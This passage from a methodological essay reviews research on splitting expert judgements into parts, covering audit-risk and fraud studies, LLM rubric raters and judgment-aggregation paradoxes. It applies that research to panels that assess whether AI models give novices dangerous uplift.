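Other research keeps the information the same and changes only how it is combined. Employers and universities can make this comparison because they eventually find out how the people they chose performed. A 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues compared holistic combination, in which an expert weighs test scores, interview ratings and other information in her head, with mechanical combination, in which a formula does it. Formulas predicted both work and academic results better. For job performance, the improvement was more than 50%, even though the experts knew the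 jobs and the organisations.

Experts can also supply the ratings that go into the formula. Armstrong and colleagues cite Einhorn's 1972 study, *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination*, in which splitting the judgement predicted the survival time of patients with Hodgkin's disease more accurately than overall judgements did. That study resembles a capability panel more than the almanac questions do, because it concerned a specialist judgement that could be checked against an outcome.

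Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, had no outcome to check the judgements against. Participants evaluated colleges in two experiments and job applicants in a third. They gave each option an overall rating and rated its characteristics one at a time, and the researchers added up the separate ratings. Participants also compared options in pairs. In the first two experiments, the sums followed the colleges' characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, which is unsurprising because each sum was made up of four ratings of those characteristics. A better test is how well the ratings matched participants' choices between pairs. The sums matched those choices more closely than the overall ratings did for a set of 10 colleges, but not for a set of 60.

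Arkes and colleagues' evidence is about consistency rather than accuracy, and the gain again came from using separate ratings and a formula together. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings. The researchers suspected that overall ratings make it easier for raters to include a consideration that appeals to them but should not count. For an auditor, an employer's wish to release the model is one such consideration.

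Hiring researchers can set a formula's weights from the records of past employees, but a capability panel has no comparable record of attacks that novices carried out with AI models. For some questions, though, the formula follows from the question itself. If an attack requires both correct help and a novice who can act on it, the organiser has to multiply the probability that the help is correct by the probability that the novice can act on correct help. No similar reasoning justifies adding a completeness sub-score to an innovation sub-score, as FUSE does.

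### Splitting a financial audit

Financial auditors face a problem closer to that of a capability panel. They judge from partial evidence whether a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and they may never learn about a fraud they missed. American auditing standards have long offered them a formula for the risk of approving accounts that contain a serious error. It multiplies three risks: the inherent risk that such an error arises, the control risk that the company's own checks miss it, and the detection risk that the auditor misses it too.

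Accountants use the formula in reverse to plan their work. Suppose an accountant will accept a 5% overall risk. She thinks there is a 50% chance that an error has arisen and escaped the company's checks, and a 50% chance that her broad review of the figures would miss it. Her detailed tests can then have at most a 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 20% chance of missing the error.

Buckless's doctoral dissertation, *Modeling External Auditors' Evaluations of Audit Risk* (1989), describes an experiment on this calculation that Jiambalvo and Waller published in 1984. They randomly divided 13 accountants from one large firm into two groups and gave them four cases. One group stated directly how much risk the detailed tests could carry. The other first assessed the remaining terms of the formula and then answered the same question. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. With only 13 people,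 the experiment could detect only a large difference, so it is weak evidence that splitting has no effect. The accountants also combined the parts in their heads, so the experiment tested only the effect of asking for them.

The audit managers in Buckless's experiment also combined the parts incorrectly by the formula's standard, because they did something closer to adding than multiplying. Other studies disagree about whether accountants generally multiply. Daniel (1988) asked 33 audit managers about real clients and found that their overall assessments did not match the products of their answers. Libby and colleagues (1985) found that 14 accountants combined inherent and control risk in a way consistent with multiplication.

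An expert can estimate the probability of each step correctly and still get the overall probability badly wrong by adding or averaging the estimates. If the model's help is 90% likely to be correct but a novice has only a 2% chance of acting on correct help, the chance of both is 1.8%, while the average is 46%. The organiser of a capability panel therefore has good reason to do the multiplication, provided the experts understood that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

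Critics of the accountants' formula have long complained that its parts are not independent. As Buckless recounts, employees who know that a company's checks are weak may be more tempted to steal, so control risk affects inherent risk. In an experiment with 124 senior auditors and managers, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy, the researchers warn that ignoring this dependence can bias the total, but argue that accountants recognise it and adjust. Clear conditional questions can deal with dependence between real events, but they don't remove the correlation between an expert's errors about those events. An expert who is too pessimistic about everything will be too pessimistic about conditional probabilities as well.

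Buckless also found that managers agreed with each other more on questions about a single audit objective than on questions about a whole account. He treats agreement as a measure of accuracy, but managers can agree and still be wrong.

### Fraud and the trustworthy executive

Later experiments studied fraud instead of errors. Accountants often analyse fraud using a "triangle" of incentive, opportunity, and an attitude that would let someone justify it. Regulators worried that an accountant who liked a company's managers would overlook signs of incentive and opportunity. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors’ Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, tested whether rating the parts separately would help. Of 52 audit managers, some rated attitude, opportunity and incentive before giving an overall fraud risk, while others gave only the overall risk.

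When the managers' attitude suggested little risk, the accountants who rated the parts responded more than the other group to evidence about incentive and opportunity, but apparently only when that evidence was also reassuring. When incentive and opportunity pointed to high risk, the two groups were equally sensitive to them. Splitting the question therefore made the accountants less worried about low-risk companies but no more worried about high-risk ones.

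Wilks and Zimbelman offered an explanation in BYU News' *Accounting policy proposals won't help catch future Enrons*. Rating the parts separately drew attention to a powerful incentive or an easy opportunity, but also to the executive's good character, and the extra trust cancelled out the extra suspicion. They thought splitting could still be useful if firms used the time they saved on safe companies to look harder at all companies.

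The same thing could happen on a capability panel. An auditor might rate a model's technical help and its safeguards separately, notice how dangerous the help is, and then find the safeguards even more reassuring. Splitting the question would then help auditors clear harmless models but not catch dangerous ones, and missing a dangerous model is the more serious mistake. No one appears to have tested this on people who audit AI models.

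Another common split, recommended by auditing standards, is to assess how likely a risk is separately from how large it would be. *The Influence of Judgment Decomposition on Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments* (Simon, Smith and Zimbelman, 2018) reports an experiment with 101 experienced auditors. Those who split the judgement this way were less concerned about high-risk fraud schemes than those who judged the risk as a whole. Two follow-up experiments with students gave the same result for higher-risk events. A summary for practitioners, *How Fraud Risk Decomposition Affects Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments* (Simon, Smith and Zimbelman, 2020), discusses this as a possible unintended consequence of the official guidance.

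Lower concern may not be a mistake. The auditors who split the question gave more coherent answers, and splitting also reduced the influence of emotional reactions on judgements of high risk, so perhaps the other auditors were too alarmed. The experiments can't settle this because they had no true level of risk to compare against. But the likelihood of a biological attack may look small while the harm is enormous, so a developer who asks experts to judge likelihood and harm separately should expect lower ratings for reasons unrelated to the model.

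Adding a part can instead raise ratings. *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments* reports an experiment in which 89 auditors used either the fraud triangle or a "diamond" that adds a fourth part, the capability to carry out the fraud. Those with the diamond gave significantly higher risk ratings. Whoever writes a panel's questionnaire therefore has some influence over the result through the choice of parts.

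### Replications and recent work

Two later studies are more favourable to splitting. Accountants who rate the parts of the fraud triangle separately also have to sort the evidence under three headings, and any benefit might come from the sorting alone. To test this, Favere-Marchesi (2013), in *Effects of Decomposition and Categorization on Fraud-Risk Assessments*, had some of his 60 audit managers only sort the evidence while others also gave separate ratings. When attitude suggested low risk, those who gave ratings were more sensitive to changes in incentive and opportunity. They also saw more need to revise the audit plan and extend the testing. This is good evidence that asking for sub-judgements has an effect beyond that of sorting the evidence. *Different Approaches to Fraud Risk Assessment and Their Implications on Audit Planning* also found that splitting made auditors' ratings differ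 more between high-risk and low-risk conditions.

The most recent of the auditing experiments concerns large companies with many subsidiaries. The accountant in charge has to decide how much audit work each subsidiary needs, and accountants tend to focus on size and neglect warning signs that do not show up in the figures. Backof, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity*, gave 88 audit partners and managers a planning exercise. Some judged each subsidiary as a whole. Others made separate judgements and wrote notes, and this second group was better at identifying and responding to the neglected risks, without responding less to size.

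The researchers had described their design in *The benefits of a 'decomposed' approach to group audit planning* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019). They built warning signs into an invented company with seven parts and had auditing experts confirm beforehand that the signs were serious. This gave the researchers something to check the answers against, which most of the fraud experiments lacked, although it was expert judgement and not a real outcome. Both groups planned the same total amount of work, but the group using the new method assigned more of it to the risky parts of the company.

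In 2019 the researchers attributed the benefit to splitting. The 2025 paper more cautiously attributes it to a combination of splitting and notetaking. The same participants did both, so notetaking may account for much of the benefit. A capability panel could easily adopt both.

In all these fraud and planning experiments, the accountant made the final judgement, so any gain came from asking for the parts. None tested whether a formula would have done better with the same answers. Fraud checklists have often done worse than unaided judgement, but Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) argue in a review of the research that formal models for combining the items could make checklists more effective.

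### Auditors who rarely learn the answer

The auditing experiments mostly measured sensitivity, meaning how much a rating changes when the evidence changes. Greater sensitivity can make an auditor less accurate if she was already reacting too strongly. Only the almanac questions and the research on hiring and medicine show improved accuracy against known answers, and in all of those studies a formula combined the separate judgements.

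Splitting a question may help even when experts have had no feedback on their verdicts. The students who estimated tobacco production had presumably never learned how accurate their estimates of it were, but they had seen people smoke and had some idea of how much a smoker gets through in a day. Armstrong and colleagues deliberately chose parts about which people had fairly good general information. Similarly, the auditors on a capability panel need not have seen an attack, but they should have experience of some of its parts.

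Some parts meet that condition. A teacher who has supervised beginners in a laboratory has watched them get stuck and knows roughly how often they recover. But a panel of biologists may know no more about whether a criminal group would persist for months after repeated failures than the Oregon volunteers knew about immigration from Argentina. Splitting is still worthwhile if it isolates that question, because the organiser can then put it to a criminologist or look for data. MacGregor and Armstrong make the same point about the population of the United States, which an organiser can look up.

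The almanac results also suggest that splitting will help more with large, unfamiliar quantities, such as the total damage from AI-assisted attacks in a year, than with moderate probabilities. SaferAI's experts disagreed most about large, unfamiliar quantities. A probability of around 25% can't be overestimated by more than a factor of four, so there is less error for splitting to remove. Splitting may also help with very small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have trouble with very small numbers too, but none of their ten questions had one as its answer.

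An auditor can also split a question into cases, estimate each one, and average the estimates weighted by how likely each case is, rather than multiplying parts together. Suppose 40% of novices have some programming experience, and 50 in 100 of them could act on the model's help, compared with 10 in 100 of the rest. The overall figure is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 in 100. If the true figure for the inexperienced group is 20 in 100, the total should be 32, so an estimate for that group that is half the true figure makes the total less than 25% too low. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses how many cases to use, since each one adds estimates that could be wrong.

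Splitting a question also takes time that the organiser could spend in other ways, such as getting a second direct estimate. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people given split questions had time for only half as many problems. If a direct estimate has a standard deviation of 1.0, as in the example at the start of this section, averaging the estimates of two auditors with independent errors reduces it to 0.71. This is close to the 0.69 from splitting the question into three parts with independent errors, and much better than the 0.98 from parts with correlated errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) finds that adding judges typically improves a panel faster than giving each judge more pieces of information. But adding judges won't correct an error that they all share, and splitting had its clearest advantage on such errors in the almanac experiments.

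MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a trial run with about 20 people before choosing a method. If people's direct estimates vary less than their estimates of the parts or the recombined total, the organiser should ask for direct estimates. Few capability panels have 20 experts available for a trial, and experts whose estimates are close could still share an error. The organiser of a small panel can instead ask each auditor for both a direct estimate and the parts, then multiply the parts for her. In an earlier experiment by MacGregor and Lichtenstein, people who had estimated the same quantity by two methods tended to settle between the two answers. An auditor whose direct estimate is 60% and whose parts multiply to 18% should find out which step accounts for the difference before she settles on a figure. She may have misread a condition, or the list of steps may have left out an easier route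 to the same harm.

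## Does splitting the question help when the rater is a language model?

Evaluators increasingly use language models as raters. The FUSE researchers used GPT-4o-mini, which gave scores well above the experts'. Many of these evaluators use rubrics. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes rubrics as replacing one holistic judgement with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and lists benchmarks for medical chat and research replication that already use them.

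Language models are also convenient subjects for experiments because their earlier answers don't carry over to a new conversation. A researcher can easily put the same case to a model as one question, as five questions together, or as five questions in separate conversations. A human expert who has already given a verdict will remember it when asked about the parts. The experiments described here come from AI evaluation, but they concern tasks such as code, essays, legal work and mathematics, and none tested ratings of dangerous capabilities.

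### One verdict or several axes

In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) studied when to trust an AI agent's action, such as a program or a database query, before it runs. They asked a second model whether the action was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a score. In one variation, the second model judged the action on several axes instead of giving a plain verdict. They used tests and reference answers as the ground truth.

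Their measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct action scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On long programs, the verdict on several axes scored 0.818, compared with 0.783 for the plain verdict. On database queries, it did worse than the plain verdict, scoring 0.648 compared with 0.670. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a rater could have an AUROC of 1 and still put every dangerous model below the developer's threshold for action.

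The differences are small. In a related test on 442 database queries, the 95% confidence interval for a plain verdict ran from 0.637 to 0.732. Comparing two methods on the same queries is more precise, but a difference of 0.022 could still be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that extra axes help only when they carry independent information. The arithmetic of averaging supports this. Suppose the error in a rater's first score has a standard deviation of 1, and that score is averaged with a second one. If the two errors are independent, the average is more accurate than the first score alone when the second error has a standard deviation below about 1.73. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.30. A second score that shares some of the first score's error therefore has to be more accurate to be worth including.

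Results on two kinds of task can't establish this explanation without evidence that the axes overlapped more for queries than for programs. Another experiment in the paper offers better support. Zhao and colleagues combined the plain verdict with the likelihood the second model assigned to the exact values in the agent's action. On tasks where the agent lacked a required piece of information, the verdict scored 0.517 and the likelihood signal 0.573, but an average of their rankings scored about 0.62. On a set where the verdict alone scored 0.733, adding the likelihood signal, which was weaker there, lowered the score to 0.720. The two signals came from different measurements of the model, so these results support the principle of independent information better than they support splitting a question.

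### Rubrics and overall judgements

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect, with rubrics doing worse than a simple choice between two answers. The researchers used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then either scored answers against detailed rubrics or chose the better of two. The rankings based on choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubrics, and choosing took less than half the time. The paper reports the same pattern when language models did the grading.

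With only three levels to put in order, one swap changes the correlation a lot. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where choices favoured the intended answer 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the rubric users scored single answers in parts while the others compared pairs of whole answers. Comparison may account for much of the advantage, but it is of limited use to a developer deciding whether a model has passed a threshold, since the better of two models may still be harmless. Comparing the new model with an older one that had already been through an uplift trial would help.

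*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, is more favourable to rubrics. It concludes that a rubric written for the particular task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else does. Both findings could be right, because two graders who follow the same rubric will tend to agree even if it leaves out something important.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared overall and criterion scores without switching to pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank all the items in the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated. The table shows the agreement between models and people on one set of argumentative student essays, with each criterion scored in a separate request.

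| What the raters scored | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay | 0.437 | 0.576 |
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.547 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.559 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.491 |

GPT-4o agreed with people more on four of the five criteria than on the whole essay, while Llama agreed with them less on all five. The human scores for whole essays and for criteria came from two datasets with somewhat different rubrics, so small differences in agreement mean little. Adding examples and context to the criteria raised GPT-4o's agreement to between 0.47 and 0.55, a bigger improvement than splitting alone, but lowered Llama's on three of the five. Organisers can't assume that a rubric that works well for one model will suit another.

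Asking about each criterion in a separate request should at least stop a model's answer on one criterion from influencing the next. For GPT-4o, separate requests gave better agreement than a combined request on four of the five criteria, by at most 0.05. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports little benefit from separation. On chemistry answers and medical conversations, judging each criterion alone instead of the whole rubric at once changed the models' accuracy relative to a specialised rating model by about two points at most. On a set of essays, one model did about six points better with the whole rubric, perhaps because a criterion is easier to interpret next to the others.

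*ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between people and models was about 20 percentage points higher with yes-or-no criteria than with criteria that had a third option for partial credit. Much of that gain may come from chance, because a random guess is right half the time with two equally common answers and a third of the time with three. Yes-or-no criteria also can't record the difference between nearly complete help and useless help.

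When judging single criteria, models can already agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of the three models tested reached about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.589 between experts.

Raters can agree on the parts of a judgement and still disagree on the whole. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a human study of 23 cases in which pairs of raters agreed on 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of single attributes (92%), but on only 246 of 396 comparisons of the overall winner (62%). Almost all the cases were chosen for disagreement, so the 62% is not typical. Still, the raters in these cases mostly saw the same strengths and weaknesses and disagreed about how much each one mattered.

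A rubric often leaves open how to weigh one quality against another. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives the example of two correct answers to an arithmetic question, one complete but not concise and the other concise but not complete. If the rubric lists both qualities without ranking them, it makes neither answer better, and a sound judge should decline to pick a winner. The same objection applies to adding up sub-scores, as FUSE does.

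### Reading each source separately

An evaluator can also split the evidence instead of the question. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) argues that interpreting evidence and combining the interpretations are different jobs. Interpreting evidence takes context and judgement, while combining the interpretations takes fixed arithmetic and the option of reaching no conclusion, which a model seldom uses when asked for an answer.

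Wu tested the first half of this idea on business records at Atlassian, a software company. Each case had one or more sources, and the model had to identify the reasons for the case's outcome. It either read all the sources in one prompt or read each source separately, with some context from earlier ones. When it read them separately, a fixed rule combined its answers. The table shows precision (the share of the reported reasons that were right), recall (the share of the true reasons that were found) and F1 (a score that balances precision and recall, averaged over cases).

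| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.645 | 0.607 | 0.614 |
| Separate reading | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.587 |
| Separate reading, with common reasons as a fallback | 0.772 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

Separate reading produced fewer false claims but missed more true reasons. In a capability evaluation, where missing a danger is the worse error, it could be the wrong choice. The test had only 33 cases, and Wu warns against treating the ranking of the methods as established. He had also removed the cases with no determinable reason, where declining to answer would have been correct.

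Many systems accept a conclusion once a fixed number of sources support it. Suppose each reader says "yes" 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 20% of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a "no" multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8. Wu's example starts from a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. With two "yes" answers and one "no", the odds become 0.25 × 4.5² × 1/8 ≈ 0.63, a probability of about 39%. With two "yes" answers and four "no", they fall to about 0.0012, a probability of roughly 0.1%. A rule that requires only two "yes" answers would accept the conclusion in both cases.

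Wu calls this count-scale drift. An evaluator who flags a model whenever two criteria look worrying will get more false alarms as the rubric grows, unless she also raises the threshold. The calculation assumes that the readers' errors are independent and that "no" is real evidence against the conclusion. If a reader stays silent because a source doesn't address the question, the silence shouldn't count. Wu proposes weighting each answer by how reliable that kind of answer has been, but this correction is untested because none of his experiments varied the combination rule.

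He expects separation to help when the number of sources varies, their reliability differs, someone has to trace the conclusion back to its evidence, and a wrong answer is worse than no answer. For a few similar and uncontested sources, he recommends a single prompt.

### Checking where the reasoning diverges

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasoning itself. Its method, AgentAuditor, cuts the written solutions of several AI agents into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing. This produces a tree that branches where the agents first disagree. At each of these points, another model receives the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps of each branch. It picks the better-supported branch, based on criteria such as factual accuracy, logic and whether the assumptions are justified.

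Across four systems of agents and four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate on average than a majority vote. A model that judged the complete solutions did about as well as the vote, so adding a judge did not help by itself. The difference was clearest when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, a case in which a majority vote always fails. On school mathematics problems of this kind, the judge of complete solutions found the right answer 6.7% of the time, and AgentAuditor found it 65.4% of the time. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97.3% of the time.

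The gains shrank with stronger models. On the same school mathematics, the improvement over voting was 3.3 to 4.1 points for the weakest model and 0.4 to 0.7 for the strongest, which already got more than 92% right by voting. All these models were small by 2026 standards. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can do little when the agents make the same mistake or when none of them has the right answer.

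A further obstacle for capability evaluations is that the researchers trained the auditing model on problems with known answers, partly to stop it from favouring the more popular branch. A human panel could still use the procedure. Since Auditors 1 and 2 in the running example disagreed only about what a novice would do next, the organiser could ask another expert that one question without having her review the whole record.

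### From model raters to human panels

Running the same language model several times is no substitute for asking several auditors. When Zhao and colleagues asked two of their agents to repeat a task, 94% to 96% of the repeated actions were identical, so five runs gave little more information than one. Comparing models from different developers is more useful. The amount by which two such models disagreed about an action predicted whether the action was correct, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80.

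Different models can still share errors, because their training data overlap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. Human experts share errors too, but a microbiologist and a police officer have learned from different experiences. Splitting a question might therefore work better with a mixed human panel than with copies of one model, whose errors on the separate parts are likely to be correlated.

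A researcher can ask a model for each sub-judgement in a separate conversation, so that no answer influences another. With a human panel, an organiser can only approximate this by giving each premise to a different expert.

The sub-judgement a rater states also may not be what produced its verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models claims to check against evidence and let them answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The instructions described the "conflicting" option in detail and demonstrated it three times. On 150 claims that a public dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, four models still chose one side between 21% and 48% of the time. Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models whose answers met Xu's validity conditions recognised the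 conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had chosen one side. Xu did not independently confirm the dataset's labels, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable verdicts.

People can also notice a problem and leave it out of their conclusion. Xu's result doesn't show how often they do, and an organiser can't erase an expert's memory to find out. But she can calculate the verdict from the sub-judgements, so that it has to depend on them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes a system in which ordinary code adds up the scores and applies the rules, and language models handle only the steps that need judgement.

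Asking for the intermediate judgements first is a weaker remedy. When Xu had models break the problem down before answering, the models ignored fewer conflicts in the evidence, but part of the improvement came from labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting. Similarly, a model asked to list reasons for concern before rating a dangerous capability might find some in a harmless answer.

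## How should sub-judgements be combined into a verdict?

An organiser who wants the verdict to depend on the sub-judgements can calculate it herself in two ways. She can work out each auditor's verdict from that auditor's answers and then pool the verdicts, or she can pool the auditors' answers to each sub-question and then work out a single verdict. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions, even with the same answers and the same logic.

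### Majorities that contradict each other

In the running example, Auditor 1 accepts both premises, Auditor 2 accepts only that the help is correct, and Auditor 3 accepts only that a novice could act on it. Under verdict-based voting, the organiser counts one "yes" and two "no" votes, so the panel finds no uplift. Under premise-based voting, she counts two votes to one in favour of each premise, so the panel finds uplift.

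Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma, though it first attracted attention in law as the "doctrinal paradox". *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on court cases and credits List and Pettit with the first mathematical treatment, in 2002, though versions had appeared as early as 1922. In the usual example, most of the judges think that a contract was valid, most think that the defendant broke it, and most think that he is not liable. These majority opinions are inconsistent even though each judge's own opinions are consistent.

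A better voting rule can't remove the problem. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) list six conditions we might want a rule to meet, and prove that no rule can meet them all when three or more questions are connected, as two premises and a verdict are. The rule should accept any answers as long as each expert is consistent, produce a consistent result, treat all the experts alike, and favour neither side in advance when the experts split between two complete sets of answers. The result on each question should depend only on the answers to that question, and it should not change if an expert switches to the group's answers.

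The theorem applies to numerical estimates as well as votes. In one example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The medians of the first two estimates multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion.

An organiser therefore has to give up either a collective answer on the premises, by using verdict-based voting, or the condition that the result on each question depends only on the answers to that question, by using premise-based voting. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes the lack of a collective answer on the premises as perhaps sufficient in law but unacceptable for judgement aggregation in general. Dietrich and List find the condition one of the easier ones to dispute, since the answers on the premises seem relevant to the verdict, but dropping it lets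 an auditor change the verdict by misreporting a premise.

### How often each procedure is wrong

A simple model shows how the choice affects accuracy. Suppose each of the three auditors has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and all their judgements are independent. The majority is right about a premise if all three auditors are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

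If both premises are true, the model is dangerous. Premise-based voting detects the danger only if a majority is right about each premise, which has probability 0.784² ≈ 0.615, so it misses the danger 38.5% of the time. Under verdict-based voting, an auditor says "yes" only if she accepts both premises, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. The chance that at least two of the three auditors say "yes" is 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.485, so verdict-based voting misses the danger 51.5% of the time.

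If only one premise is true, the model is harmless. Premise-based voting raises a false alarm when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has a probability of 0.784 × 0.216 ≈ 16.9%. A single auditor makes this mistake 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, and at least two of the three make it 11.4% of the time. The table also covers the case in which neither premise is true, and a panel of eleven.

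| | One auditor | Three, by verdict | Three, by premise | Eleven, by verdict | Eleven, by premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true: danger missed | 51.0% | 51.5% | 38.5% | 52.7% | 15.0% |
| One premise true: false alarm | 21.0% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Neither premise true: false alarm | 9.0% | 2.3% | 4.7% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

When the danger is real, three auditors who vote on the verdict do slightly worse than one auditor alone, and eleven do worse still. Each auditor has a 51% chance of missing the danger, because she must get both sub-judgements right to detect it, and majority voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. Premise-based voting instead takes the majority on each sub-judgement, where each auditor is more likely to be right than wrong.

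With three auditors, the two procedures differ only when the answers form the pattern in the running example, where one auditor accepts both premises, another only the first, and the third only the second. If both premises are true, this pattern has a probability of 6 × 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 13.0%, because the three sets of answers can be assigned to the auditors in six ways. If only one is true, the probability is 6 × 0.21 × 0.49 × 0.09 ≈ 5.6%. These probabilities are the differences between the two procedures in the first two rows of the table. The pattern is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as likely when the model is dangerous as when only one premise holds, so it gives the organiser some evidence of danger even though most of her auditors voted "no".

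### When verdict-based voting does better

Bovens and Rabinowicz asked which procedure is more likely to find the truth, first in *Democracy and Argument* and again in *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006). Their example is a university department voting on whether a candidate deserves a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research. They distinguish reaching the right verdict from reaching it for the right reasons.

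Premise-based voting is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. With three auditors who are each right about each premise 70% of the time, majority votes on each premise get both right in 61.5% of cases, while most of the auditors are individually right about both in only 48.5%. The reasons matter to a developer. If a panel clears a model because it judges the model's help to be wrong, when the help is actually right but too hard for a novice, the developer will test the wrong thing in the next model.

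If only the verdict matters, verdict-based voting is sometimes better, because it is more often right by accident. An auditor who rejects a true premise and accepts a false one still gives the correct verdict of "no". Bovens and Rabinowicz find that such accidents matter most when there are few voters, when each is not very competent, and when the premises are unlikely to be true.

For three voters, their model gives an exact boundary. Let *p* be each auditor's chance of being right about a premise, and let *q* be the chance that each premise is true before anyone examines the model. Premise-based voting gives the right verdict more often when

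*p*/(1 − *p*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) > 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

If *q* is one half, premise-based voting is more accurate than verdict-based voting only when the auditors are right more than 70.7% of the time, so at 70% the two procedures are almost tied. If *q* is 20%, the auditors need to be right about 91% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time at that *q*, premise-based voting gives the wrong verdict in 9.9% of cases and verdict-based voting in 7.2%.

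But a panel that always said "no" would be wrong only when both premises were true, which would be just 4% of those cases. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide for a developer who mainly wants to avoid missing a danger. In this example, premise-based voting is the better choice if she considers a missed danger more than about 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the rates of missed dangers and false alarms without considering how often dangerous cases occur. They count false alarms only in the most difficult harmless case, where one premise is true. When a missed danger is at least as bad as a false alarm, premise-based voting is better for every panel size and every level of competence above one half. With three auditors who are right 70% of the time, verdict-based voting is better only if a false alarm is more than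 7/3 times as bad as a miss. A developer can use this result more easily than Bovens and Rabinowicz's, because she can decide how bad each error would be but seldom knows how common dangerous models are.

Alabert and Farré also suggest a compromise for larger panels. The panel accepts the verdict if the auditors who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first premise and those who reject the second, counted separately. Suppose that in a panel of seven, three auditors accept both premises, two accept only the first, and two accept only the second. Verdict-based voting rejects a finding of danger by four to three, but the compromise accepts it because three auditors accept both premises and only two reject each one. With three or five auditors, the compromise gives the same result as verdict-based voting.

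Premise-based voting's advantage in avoiding misses also depends on the model being dangerous only if every condition holds. Suppose instead that a model is dangerous if it helps with either a stolen password or a software flaw. One auditor thinks only the first route works, another thinks only the second does, and a third thinks neither does. A majority rejects each route, but two of the three auditors think the model is dangerous. If one route works and each auditor is right about each route 70% of the time, premise-based voting misses the danger in 16.9% of cases and verdict-based voting in 11.4%. A developer who wants to avoid misses would therefore be wrong to use premise-based voting for every question.

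All these figures assume separability and independent errors. If the three auditors always make the same mistakes, they give the same answers, and the two procedures always produce the same verdict.

Premise-based voting lets the organiser ask each auditor only some of the questions, a practical advantage that the model leaves out. Three biologists could judge whether the help is correct, and three teachers could judge whether a novice could follow it. If each is right 85% of the time on her own subject, the panel misses a real danger 11.8% of the time. Such a panel can't use verdict-based voting, because nobody on it has judged both premises.

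### Products of averages

Yes-or-no answers hide how sure an auditor is. An auditor who thinks two independent premises are each 60% likely will accept both, even though she puts the chance that both are true at only 36%. Her verdict is "no" by the usual standard of more likely than not, but a developer might well want to act on a 36% chance of serious harm. Asking for probabilities avoids this conflict, but the organiser still has to choose the order in which to combine them.

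Suppose two experts estimate the probability of success for each of the two steps in an attack. One gives 0.9 for the first step and 0.1 for the second, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each expert's estimates gives 0.09 for the whole attack, so the average of their verdicts is also 0.09. If the organiser averages the estimates for each step first, she gets 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25, almost three times as high.

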